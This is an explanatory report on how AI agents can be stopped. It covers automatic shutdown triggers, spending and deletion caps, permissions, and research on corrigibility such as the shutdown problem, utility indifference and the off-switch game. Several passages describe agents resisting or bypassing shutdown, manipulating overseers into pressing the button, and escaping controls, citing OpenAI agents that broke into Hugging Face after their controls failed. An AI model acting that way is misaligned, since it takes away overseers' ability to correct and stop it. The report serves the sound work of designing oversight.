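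The safeguard halted the marketplace but left the seller's program running. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program went on selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. A second crisis began in other securities at about the time of the pause. An automatic stop at one exchange has only a limited effect on trading elsewhere.

The exchange could let a machine make this decision partly because a mistake would have done little harm. After a false stop, trading resumes in five seconds and traders keep their orders. Designers can use a sensitive trigger for a pause like that, but they would want much better evidence before letting a machine end a long job and discard its work.

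The shortness of the pause was also a weakness. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause worked well that day, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event. Many traders, a large number of them with their own programs, were ready to respond as soon as trading stopped. An agent that pauses for five seconds in the middle of the night will probably resume with nothing changed. Its pause has to last until a person or a monitor has investigated the cause.

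### Automatic stops in current use

AI companies are moving towards automatic stops, but the best-documented arrangement still depends on people. OpenAI published a plan in August 2026 for stopping harmful activity sooner, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Monitoring programs examine the models' written reasoning and tool use. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff may end the experiment immediately, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

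Under ordinary supervision, someone who can't decide whether an agent is misbehaving may well leave it running. Under this rule, they pause it if they are still unsure when the half-hour ends. But the rule still depends on someone answering the page and following it. OpenAI was also working on a true dead man's handle, which would terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short period.

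Reactor operators have 30 minutes to think while automatic protection, which acts first, keeps the plant safe, whereas an agent at OpenAI may keep working while the staff think. If a notification took the full 30 minutes to reach the staff and they then used their own 30, the agent would be paused an hour after the monitor detected a problem. That could be acceptable for an agent searching through old files in a sealed test, but an agent deleting 3 records a second would delete 10,800 in that hour.

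OpenAI intends to go further, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as its end goal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) describes a September 2026 letter in which the company told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing the capability. The plan is evidence of what OpenAI considers necessary, but only a working system can show how often shutdowns happen in time or by mistake.

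Other products already have automatic stops called "kill switches", and one is very slow. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other routine work. Its customers can set a rule that starts an agent whenever a record meets some condition, but a badly written rule may start the agent on the same record repeatedly. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that finds such rules and can disable them.

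By default, the feature checks once a day for at least 25 records that have each reached a limit of five starts within 24 hours. It e-mails the owner a warning after the first and second days over the limit, and can disable the rule only after a third consecutive day. By then the rule has started the agent at least 25 × 5 × 3 = 375 times. If the owner switches the rule back on without fixing it, the count restarts at day one.

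ServiceNow designed this feature to save its customers money, since they pay for each start, and three days of unnecessary charges may be tolerable. But it would be nearly useless as protection against a destructive agent, because an agent that started once and erased a database would count as a single start.

An automatic stop avoids human delays but can still be slow, because its designer chooses how often the check runs and how many failures it takes to act. Checking every minute and acting on the first failure would cut the three days to about a minute, but would cause more false stops. ServiceNow's customers can adjust the thresholds and choose whether the kill switch disables anything. By default it is set to "warn only", so it sends e-mails each day, and the agent keeps starting until someone reads one and acts on it.

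## The case for limiting what an agent can do before it is stopped

A lease or an automatic trigger stops an agent sooner, but until then the agent can do anything its access allows. Some engineers would therefore limit the agent's access first. If an agent can delete only a few records, or if its owner can undo any deletion it makes, the time it takes to stop the agent matters much less.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made this case in a blog post on 23 November 2026. In a passage reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he wrote that drivers rely mainly on ordinary brakes, steering and suspension to keep them safe, and use the emergency brake as a last resort. He wants engineers to build AI systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them",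 as Bensinger (2026) quotes him in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*.

The words "regardless of what's running inside them" matter because companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may not behave like the old one. Garman therefore thinks it unwise to rely on a model's good record. In TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026), he compares models to water, which has no desire to get into a basement but will seep through any crack in the foundation.

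The comparison with cars fits less well, because ordinary brakes and steering need an attentive driver. Garman's controls are more like a speed limiter, which works even if the driver isn't paying attention. Although AWS sells such controls, and Garman was urging customers to deploy AI boldly a week before the company's annual conference, anyone can check the arithmetic behind his argument.

### Permissions, identities and stages

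The most basic limit is on what an agent can access. Garman's rule is that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Even that maximum is generous, because the person may know things the agent doesn't. A company lets a manager delete any customer's record because she knows which customers have asked for deletion, but an agent with the same access may not know. If an agent has to tidy up 200 closed accounts and has permission for only those accounts, it can't delete any others, even if nobody stops it.

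Dividing up a company's systems also gives people more time to stop an agent. Caudill (2021), writing about intruders and rogue employees before such agents existed, notes that this can slow attackers or keep them from more valuable targets. If an agent has to request access to each new system, its supervisors have a chance to ask why it needs it.

Permissions like these are hard to enforce if the agent logs in as its owner, because its requests to the mail service or database look the same as the owner's. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, wants every agent to have its own identity, credentials and log, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*. The log would show which agent changed a setting and for which employee. The company could also cut off that agent without locking the employee out.

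AWS sells a service, AgentCore, that gives agents identities, restricts their access and records what they do. But large companies run agents on several clouds and in many other vendors' products, and need to govern all of these agents together. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this problem.

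A staged rollout limits how many people or records a new system can affect at first. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Surfing Complexity's *CrowdStrike* notes that the company's own analysis listed staged deployment among the remedies.

If a company with 10,000 customers lets a new agent handle 100 of them for a week, a fault that affects everyone would harm 100 customers instead of 10,000. But a fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of showing up among the first 100 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). In a second stage with 1,000 customers, the chance is about 63 percent.

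The early stages of a rollout must also resemble the later ones. Yue in effect staged hers by starting with a practice inbox, where the agent worked well for weeks. It went wrong in the real inbox, which was so much bigger that the harness had to compress the conversation.

### The arithmetic of a cap

Without a cap,

damage = rate of harm × time to stop.

The agent in the first invented example, which deletes 3 items a second and halts after 110 seconds, therefore destroys 330. With a cap,

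damage = rate of harm × time to stop, or the cap, whichever is smaller.

If the database requires a person's confirmation before it deletes more than 20 items, the agent reaches the limit in under 7 seconds and has to wait. The owner loses 20 items whether the operator responds in 110 seconds or sleeps until morning. An agent ten times as fast would reach the limit in less than a second, and the owner would still lose 20 items.

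The cap also helps when the stop fails altogether, which may happen in about half of cases in the other invented example. Without a cap, the agent then keeps deleting until something else halts it or it runs out of items.

But each confirmation allows another 20 deletions, so an operator who clicks "yes" three times without reading brings the loss to 80. And if forty agents each have their own allowance of 20, together they can delete 800 items. An owner who can't accept losing that many needs one cap on the agents' combined deletions.

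A cap on the rate of deletion only slows the damage. An owner who can bear to lose 100 items has about 33 seconds to stop an agent that deletes 3 a second. If the database allows only one deletion every 3 seconds, she has five minutes, which is plenty for an operator who needs 110 seconds. But if nobody notices for eight hours, she loses 9,600 items, so a careful owner would cap both the rate and the total number of deletions.

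Spending caps work the same way, and companies want them for ordinary business reasons. In his conference speech in December, Garman said he often hears that unpredictable costs keep customers from deploying AI, according to TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026). An agent stuck in a loop that costs $4 a minute would spend $1,920 in eight hours, while a $50 cap would stop it after twelve and a half minutes. But the cap has to check the total before each purchase. If the meter updates only once an hour, the agent could spend up to $240 more before the cap takes effect.

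The table applies different limits to the agent that deletes 3 items a second. All the numbers are invented. The last two rows assume that stopping the agent also cancels any pending deletions and that the agent can't empty the bin.

| Limit | Items lost if the agent halts after 110 seconds | Items lost if it halts after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 10,800 |
| One deletion every 3 seconds | 37 | 1,200 |
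| Access to only 200 items | 200 | 200 |
| 20 deletions before confirmation | 20 | 20 |
| Each deletion takes effect after 10 minutes | 0 | 9,000 |
| Deleted items stay in a recovery bin for 30 days | 0 for good, 330 to restore | 0 for good, 10,800 to restore |

### Delays and recovery bins

A delay holds an action in a queue before it takes effect, so that someone can cancel it. A delayed action goes ahead if nobody responds, unlike one that needs approval, so a delay is a form of supervision that gives people more time to interrupt.

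That extra time can determine whether the operator stops the agent soon enough. The owner who can lose only 100 items had 33 seconds, and her operator needed 110. If every deletion waits ten minutes, the operator has 633 seconds. She can use some of that time to find out what the agent was doing instead of guessing, which also makes her less likely to halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong. But the stop must clear the queue, or the deletions waiting there will still go ahead after the agent has halted.

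If the system keeps deleted items in a recovery bin for 30 days, people have a month to save them instead of half a minute. The operator who was at lunch can restore everything when she gets back. The extra time may also be enough for a supervisor who is bad at spotting trouble. If she checks the agent's work once a day and has only a 20 percent chance of noticing the missing items each time, she has a 99.9 percent chance of noticing at least once in 30 days (1 − 0.8³⁰). That assumes the checks are independent, which is optimistic, because someone who reads the same uninformative summary every day will probably keep missing the same thing.

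The agent also must not be able to empty the trash. If it can only move mail there, its owner can restore the mail, but if it can also empty the trash, the 30 days offer no protection. Restoring items doesn't always undo the harm. A clinic that loses its appointment list for a morning may have every entry back by noon, but some patients will already have gone home.

The bin also keeps deleted items for only a month. If nobody notices the agent for 31 days, the first day's deletions, 259,200 items at 3 a second, are permanently lost. A reminder to the owner before the bin empties would help if she reads it.

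### When one action is enough

A cap on the number of actions does not prevent harm that takes only one action. Under a limit of 20, an agent could still e-mail a customer's medical history to a stranger in one small transfer of data, or pay out $450,000, the sum the OpenAI researcher claims to have lost from his cryptocurrency wallet, in a single transaction.

A cap on payments should limit the amount of money instead of the number of transactions. If the researcher had given his agent a separate wallet containing $500, it could have lost at most $500. A limit on each payment also helps, but the total needs a limit too, since a hundred payments of $500 come to $50,000. A cap on deletions should likewise limit the number of files, because deleting one folder can remove 10,000 of them.

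Secrets are harder to protect because stopping a leak partway helps little. The owner can change a leaked password, but nobody can undo the leak of a patient's diagnosis. Delaying outgoing messages gives someone a chance to catch the leak, and requiring approval for messages to strangers gives them a better chance. The surest protection is to keep the agent from reading the secret or, if it must read it, from sending anything outside the company. Under Brandwine's proposal, the limits also depend on what is at stake. An agent that sorts documents could work fairly freely, while one that can delete databases or transfer money would have much stricter limits.

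Requiring approval for irreversible actions is practical if they are rare. At the rate in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make about eight approval requests a day. An agent that only pays invoices would make far more.

### The cost of limits

Limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Under a cap of 20, the manager whose 4,000 customers all asked the company to erase their data would have to confirm about 200 times. At 10 seconds each, the confirmations would take her more than half an hour, and she would probably stop reading them long before the end. Garman concedes that companies will use agents they can't trust only for "small, constrained tasks".

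In a 2024 paper, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues warned that companies might have to cut back on costly human checks or lose out to rivals that did. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* replies that people already delegate work to employees who could pursue their own goals, and have many ways to monitor and supervise them. These methods cost money and are imperfect, but most people are comfortable hiring others anyway.

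How much a limit hinders the work depends a lot on how well it fits the job. The manager could approve the list of 4,000 customers once, and the database could then let the agent delete only those records. This would take her a few minutes and would be safer than 200 hurried confirmations. This works because she knows in advance what the agent should delete. When a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow, nobody can say beforehand which files it will need to change, so a tight limit gets in the way much more.

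People loosen limits that annoy them. In the same Understanding AI article, the author describes testing Claude Code, which kept asking for permission to run commands. He often didn't understand what a command was for, quickly tired of approving them, and gave the agent blanket permission for many common ones. Many of the experienced users in Anthropic's study also loosened such limits.

Swami Sivasubramanian, who leads AWS's work on agents, responds in Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* that people should set the broad limits and leave the repetitive checking to machines. People have less reason to remove a cap that seldom interferes with ordinary work. If 99 in 100 normal jobs delete no more than 20 items and an agent does 300 jobs a day, a cap of 20 deletions per job interrupts about three jobs a day. Raising the cap to 1,000 might end those interruptions,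 but a job could then wrongly delete 1,000 items. An employer can also require a second person to approve a higher cap, so that an irritated user can't raise it on impulse.

### Limits that fail

A limit works only if someone has set it up correctly. An administrator may type 2,000 instead of 20, apply the cap to the test database and forget the real one, or leave an old account with full access. Everything then looks normal until the agent passes the point where it should have stopped.

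Limits are as easy to test as an off-switch. A tester can have a program delete 21 worthless records and check whether the database blocks the last deletion. Repeating the test after every change takes little effort. Garman wants developers to stress-test their controls, and van der Hout adds that customers who get their agents and controls from one provider still need a way to check that the controls work.

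AWS hopes to go beyond testing with Greenlight, which it announced in preview in December 2026. Greenlight is meant to keep agents within bounds using automated reasoning, a way of proving mathematically that software obeys given rules. Sivasubramanian says it offers mathematical certainty and will stop rogue behaviour. He also says that many agents never pass security review because nobody can guarantee they will always follow the rules, so a convincing guarantee could let companies use agents more. But a proof can only establish that an agent keeps to the rules as written, so if an administrator typed a limit of 2,000 by mistake, Greenlight could enforce it.

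Garman's remark about water is also a reason to keep a good off-switch. If a model will go through any gap, the limits on it must have no gaps, and few engineers would promise that. Mint reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's controls failed to keep its models off the internet during a security test, and the models carried out about 17,600 logged actions over several days in the attack on Hugging Face. After the controls failed, the damage again depended on how soon someone detected the attack and stopped it.

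A second limit can protect against a mistake in the first. If the harness allows 20 deletions and the database allows 50, an agent whose harness fails can still delete only 50 items. If each limit fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. The failures aren't independent if one administrator makes the same mistake when setting both limits.

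## The case for agents that accept being switched off

Garman wants limits that hold no matter what the model does. Many alignment theorists expect future agents to plan well enough to find gaps in such limits and ways around an off-switch, so they would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for either.

### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the argument with a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes his summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If someone switches the machine off on the way, it fails. A machine that plans well enough would therefore find that disabling the switch improves its chances. It needs no fear of death for this, only the goal, and the same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. ("Want" and "prefer"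 are shorthand in this literature. An agent prefers an outcome if its design leads it to choose actions that bring the outcome about.)

Knowing what its makers intended would not make an agent with the wrong goal accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that such an agent would judge any proposed correction by the goal it already has, and so count it as a loss.

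Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument considers one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on against their wishes would then serve one goal at the expense of another. Nobody can predict what the agent would do without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to predict what a model would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

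### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent does at least four things:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- it does not manipulate or deceive them
- it tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault
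- it preserves their ability to correct it as it changes, and creates only agents that are corrigible too

They think penalizing each kind of resistance isn't enough. If an agent gains by misleading people, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They also think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, so they would not be content with Garman's limits alone.

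It is hard to set the right incentives even for a simple agent with a job to do and a shutdown button. The agent maximizes utility, a numerical score, which it earns either by doing the job or by shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent loses 6 when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent that. If shutting down is worth 16, the agent gains 6, so it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Making shutdown worth exactly 10 removes both reasons, but only until the utility the agent expects from the job changes.

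A technique called utility indifference adjusts an agent's reward so that shutting down always gives it as much as it would have expected from carrying on. But an agent built this way plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange behaviour. In one example from *Corrigibility*, the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected reward from watching the toss is 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, it now expects a reward of 10. It would build the arm and cause its own shutdown half the time, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

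Such an agent also has no reason to make other machines respond to the shutdown button. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't delay its work even slightly to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a solution even for this small case. Perez finds that engineers have since made real progress on resistance to shutdown but still lack a robust solution.

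### Learning from interruptions

Stopping an agent that learns by trial and error can also teach it the wrong lesson. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it goes out, it rains, and a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though its owner considers the boxes outside more important. An agent that learns from its interruptions could also learn to disable its off-switch.

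One proposed remedy is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns about its task. During an interruption, the agent follows substitute instructions, such as "stop moving". Afterwards, it should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, rates an action by the best the agent could do next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa, a related method, uses what the agent actually did next, forced or not, so it needs to be modified.

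The guarantee has a drawback for anyone who wants an emergency stop, because some presses of the button can have no effect early on. This allowance is needed because a learning agent has to keep exploring, and constant interruptions could prevent that. Under one schedule permitted by the proof, one press in ten fails in a situation the agent has met 100 times, and one in a hundred fails after 10,000 times. Other schedules miss fewer. As Orseau and Armstrong make clear, the theory also covers only what happens once someone has pressed the button, not whether anyone will press it.

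### Thornley's shutdown problem

As Thorstad describes, the philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the problem in 2024 as three conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, it should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition rules out the trivial solution of an agent that is easy to stop because it never does anything.

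Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He assumes that its preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. So under these assumptions, an agent that leaves the button alone can't prefer either result, which is hard to combine with a strong preference for getting its job done.

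An agent would not necessarily interfere with being switched off. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but would rather drop it once he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thorstad also warns that the technical solutions proposed so far make models considerably worse at their work, so he wants better evidence that agents resist shutdown before developers adopt them.

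### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent serve a person whose wishes it only partly knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of this arrangement. The best-known version is a short game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can do one of three things:

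- act at once, bypassing her, which is worth E[U], the average value of the action
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting her decide

If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. In other words, it yields whichever of U and 0 is larger, written max(U,0), and its average value is E[max(U,0)]. Since max(U,0) is never less than U and never less than 0, the same holds for the averages:

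E[max(U,0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U,0)] ≥ 0.

The robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if the action's value, U, might be positive or negative. Suppose the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

The robot gains by deferring because it learns something about U from her decision. It gains nothing if it is already certain of U or if her decision has no connection with U. If she presses the switch at random, deferring to her never beats the better of the robot's other two choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch.

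Most adults judge better than a toddler but not perfectly. Suppose the person is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one. In the example above, deferring is still the best choice if she is wrong less than about 37 percent of the time. But if the robot puts the chance of +10 at 99 percent, acting at once is worth 9.5, and deferring is worth less if she is wrong more than about 4 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

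Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows as the agent has more actions to choose from. Soares and colleagues raise the deeper objection that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers are wrong about what the agent should be trying to find out. In their deliberately simple example, an agent has to maximize people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

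### Adding attention to the game

The person in the game always looks at the proposal, but someone overseeing forty agents may not. The extension that follows is original to this report.

Suppose the person looks at a proposal with probability p. If she looks, she decides well, and the result is worth E[max(U,0)] as before. If she doesn't, the harness can either let the action go ahead, which is worth E[U], or keep it waiting, which is worth 0. Deferring is then worth

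p E[max(U,0)] + (1 − p) E[U] if unreviewed actions go ahead,

p E[max(U,0)] if they wait.

With the same numbers as before and p = 0.5, letting unreviewed actions go ahead gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1, and making them wait gives 0.5 × 7 = 3.5.

The first formula minus the second is (1 − p) E[U], where 1 − p is the share of proposals she doesn't look at. So unless she looks at every proposal, waiting is better exactly when E[U] is negative. The difference grows in proportion to the share she doesn't look at.

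| Share of proposals she looks at | Unreviewed actions go ahead | Unreviewed actions wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10% | −3.8 | 0.7 |
| 0% | −5.0 | 0.0 |

The default hardly matters when the person is attentive, but when they look at only one proposal in ten, it determines whether the arrangement does more harm than good.

The default for unreviewed actions also affects whether the robot still has a reason to defer. If those actions go ahead, deferring is never worse than acting at once. But in this example, if the human looks at fewer than about 42 percent of proposals, the robot would serve her better by switching itself off than by deferring.

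If unreviewed actions wait, deferring is never worse than switching off, but it can be worse than acting. Suppose the chance of +10 is 0.9 and the chance of −40 is 0.1. Acting is then worth 5. With p = 0.5, deferring is worth only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, because the owner never reviews half of the proposals, and most of those were good. A robot designed purely to serve her would then have a reason to bypass her. It has this reason whenever p is less than E[U] / E[max(U,0)], which is about 56 percent here. An owner who wants such actions to wait therefore can't rely on the robot's incentives to make it defer, and needs a gate that it can't bypass.

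The comparison assumes that waiting does no harm. If leaving an action undone reduces utility by c, as when a bill goes unpaid, waiting is better only when E[U] is below −c. The comparison also assumes that she is as likely to look at a good proposal as at a bad one. If an alert draws her attention to the bad ones, letting the rest go ahead is safer than the formula implies.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

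A person who looks at every proposal may still lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show how this changes the result. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and the agent has code that suits either the old version of her operating system or the new one. The agent knows which code it has, and she knows which version she runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

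| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she can't tell which code it has and has to decide by the averages. The average is −1 on the old version, so she blocks the code there, and +2 on the new version, where she allows it. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

The agent can do better by running the old code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asking only about the new code. The person then knows that any question is about the new code, and she allows that code only on the new version, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75. The agent bypasses the off-switch half the time, even though it shares her aims exactly and she never reasons badly.

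If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly every time. The average would rise to 2, and the agent could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows. But giving her only some of the missing information can make the agent defer less often. In a variant of the example, the agent asks less often when she knows her full version number than when she knows only its first digit. More communication can have the same effect if it is still limited. A supervisor who sees a one-line summary of each request has only some of the agent's information, and a slightly longer summary would not necessarily give the agent more reason to ask.

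These results assume that the agent asks only once and that asking places no burden on the operator. Garber and colleagues note that the original off-switch result also depends on feedback placing no burden on the human. But each question takes time that a busy operator could have spent on another agent. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

### An agent whose main goal is to shut down

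Conitzer says that designing agents to accept being switched off works well only if people can judge when to shut them down and then act on that judgment. He doubts that either is assured, because advanced systems may be hard to assess and people may not want to give up the benefits of using them.

One proposal reverses Russell's argument by giving the agent the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. An agent of ordinary ability can't reach its own shutdown button, so it does the useful work instead, but an agent that became dangerously capable could reach the button and would press it.

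Conitzer would put the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox should be as strong as possible. The inner one should be weak enough that any agent with a worrying ability could leave it and shut itself down. The agent's own abilities would trigger the shutdown, so nobody would have to notice them first.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, make a similar proposal and describe this behaviour as a tripwire. They also respond to the worry that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off, a problem they consider less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

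Conitzer sketches a proof that his design would prevent dangerous agents, and acknowledges that it assumes a lot. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and build a way to the button for each. Abilities must not jump suddenly from one tested system to the next. The agent must press the button immediately, without first changing the world to ensure that it stays off. People must then stop building stronger agents, though they might be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also worries that people could come to depend on an agent for years before it found a way to shut itself down.

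The design wouldn't help with many everyday accidents, because it responds to an agent's ability rather than to the harm the agent does. Deleting the wrong customer's records takes no unusual ability, so an agent could do it without being able to reach the button.

### What willingness to stop can supply

Corrigibility helps most once someone has decided to stop the agent. A corrigible agent would have obeyed Yue's messages, for example, even though OpenClaw passed them to the model as ordinary text. Corrigibility also protects the other kinds of off-switch, since a capable agent that worked against them could delay its shutdown indefinitely. And because a corrigible agent reports a broken shutdown button, its owner may learn of the fault before an emergency.

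But an agent's willingness to be switched off does little to speed up the earlier steps. In the first invented example, even a perfectly willing agent would save at most 5 of the 110 seconds.

An agent can shorten those steps by stopping to ask. But in the off-switch game, it has a reason to ask only when it is uncertain about what its owner wants, and an agent that has lost an instruction, as Yue's had, may be quite sure.

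## Whether a person can act before the harm is done

An agent that would stop as soon as someone asked can still finish doing the damage first, because people take time to ask. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), decades before AI agents existed.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Machines of the 1950s already did some tasks much faster than people. Wiener concluded that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished, when their criticism was no longer useful. Similarly, a car can hit a wall before the driver has time to react to seeing it.

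Wiener thought that a lack of information was as dangerous as a lack of time. People control a machine by watching what it does and adjusting, so an off-switch doesn't help someone who has no evidence yet that anything is wrong. He compared this to ataxia, in which patients can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their limbs, even though their muscles work. If a machine processes data faster than its owners can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

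Norbert Wiener advised that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. This is a stricter requirement than corrigibility, since a corrigible agent could have the wrong goal and still let people correct it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. Wiener had used such programs as evidence that machines could escape their makers' control, and Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. He also argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by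 rules the programmer specified. In draft comments two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

Samuel's argument is about where a machine's aims come from and doesn't address the point about speed. A machine with no will of its own can still carry out a mistaken instruction before its owner cancels it. Samuel also set malfunctions aside because they are infrequent, but if a machine acts a thousand times a second, a fault that occurs once in ten years can do a great deal of harm in its first minute.

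Early warning can make up for slow reactions, so people may be able to stop even a fast machine. A hurricane forecast three days ahead, for example, gives a town time to evacuate that it wouldn't have in the final minute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people can recognize a dangerous process and act while intervention still works. They note that control may remain adequate even while AI systems improve faster than people's means of controlling them, if there was enough margin to begin with. For an off-switch, the margin is the time to harm minus the time to stop. Doubling an agent's speed halves the time to harm, but some margin may remain.

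### How long drivers take to resume control

Research on automated cars gives some idea of how quickly people can step in. Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, such as a road with missing lane markings, and then signal the driver to take over. Take-over time is measured from that signal, or from the dangerous event if there is no signal, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It therefore covers three of the steps in stopping an agent: noticing the alert, deciding what to do and reaching the controls.

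*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

That figure measures how much the averages differed and gives little information about how much individual drivers differed. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In the experiment with the slowest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown, and the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds.

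Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which shows more directly what speeds people up or slows them down. Each of the figures for closed eyes, type of alarm and anticipation comes from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time available | +1.35 s |
| The driver is holding a device | +1.33 s |
| The driver's eyes are closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
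| The driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| The alarm uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

Drivers who have extra time may use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they take over, so a slow response doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't have responded faster. Zhang and colleagues summarize an earlier review of eleven studies, which found that drivers with more time took over later but better. Liang (2025) notes the same pattern in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Drivers with very little time sometimes brake or steer so hard that the response itself is dangerous.

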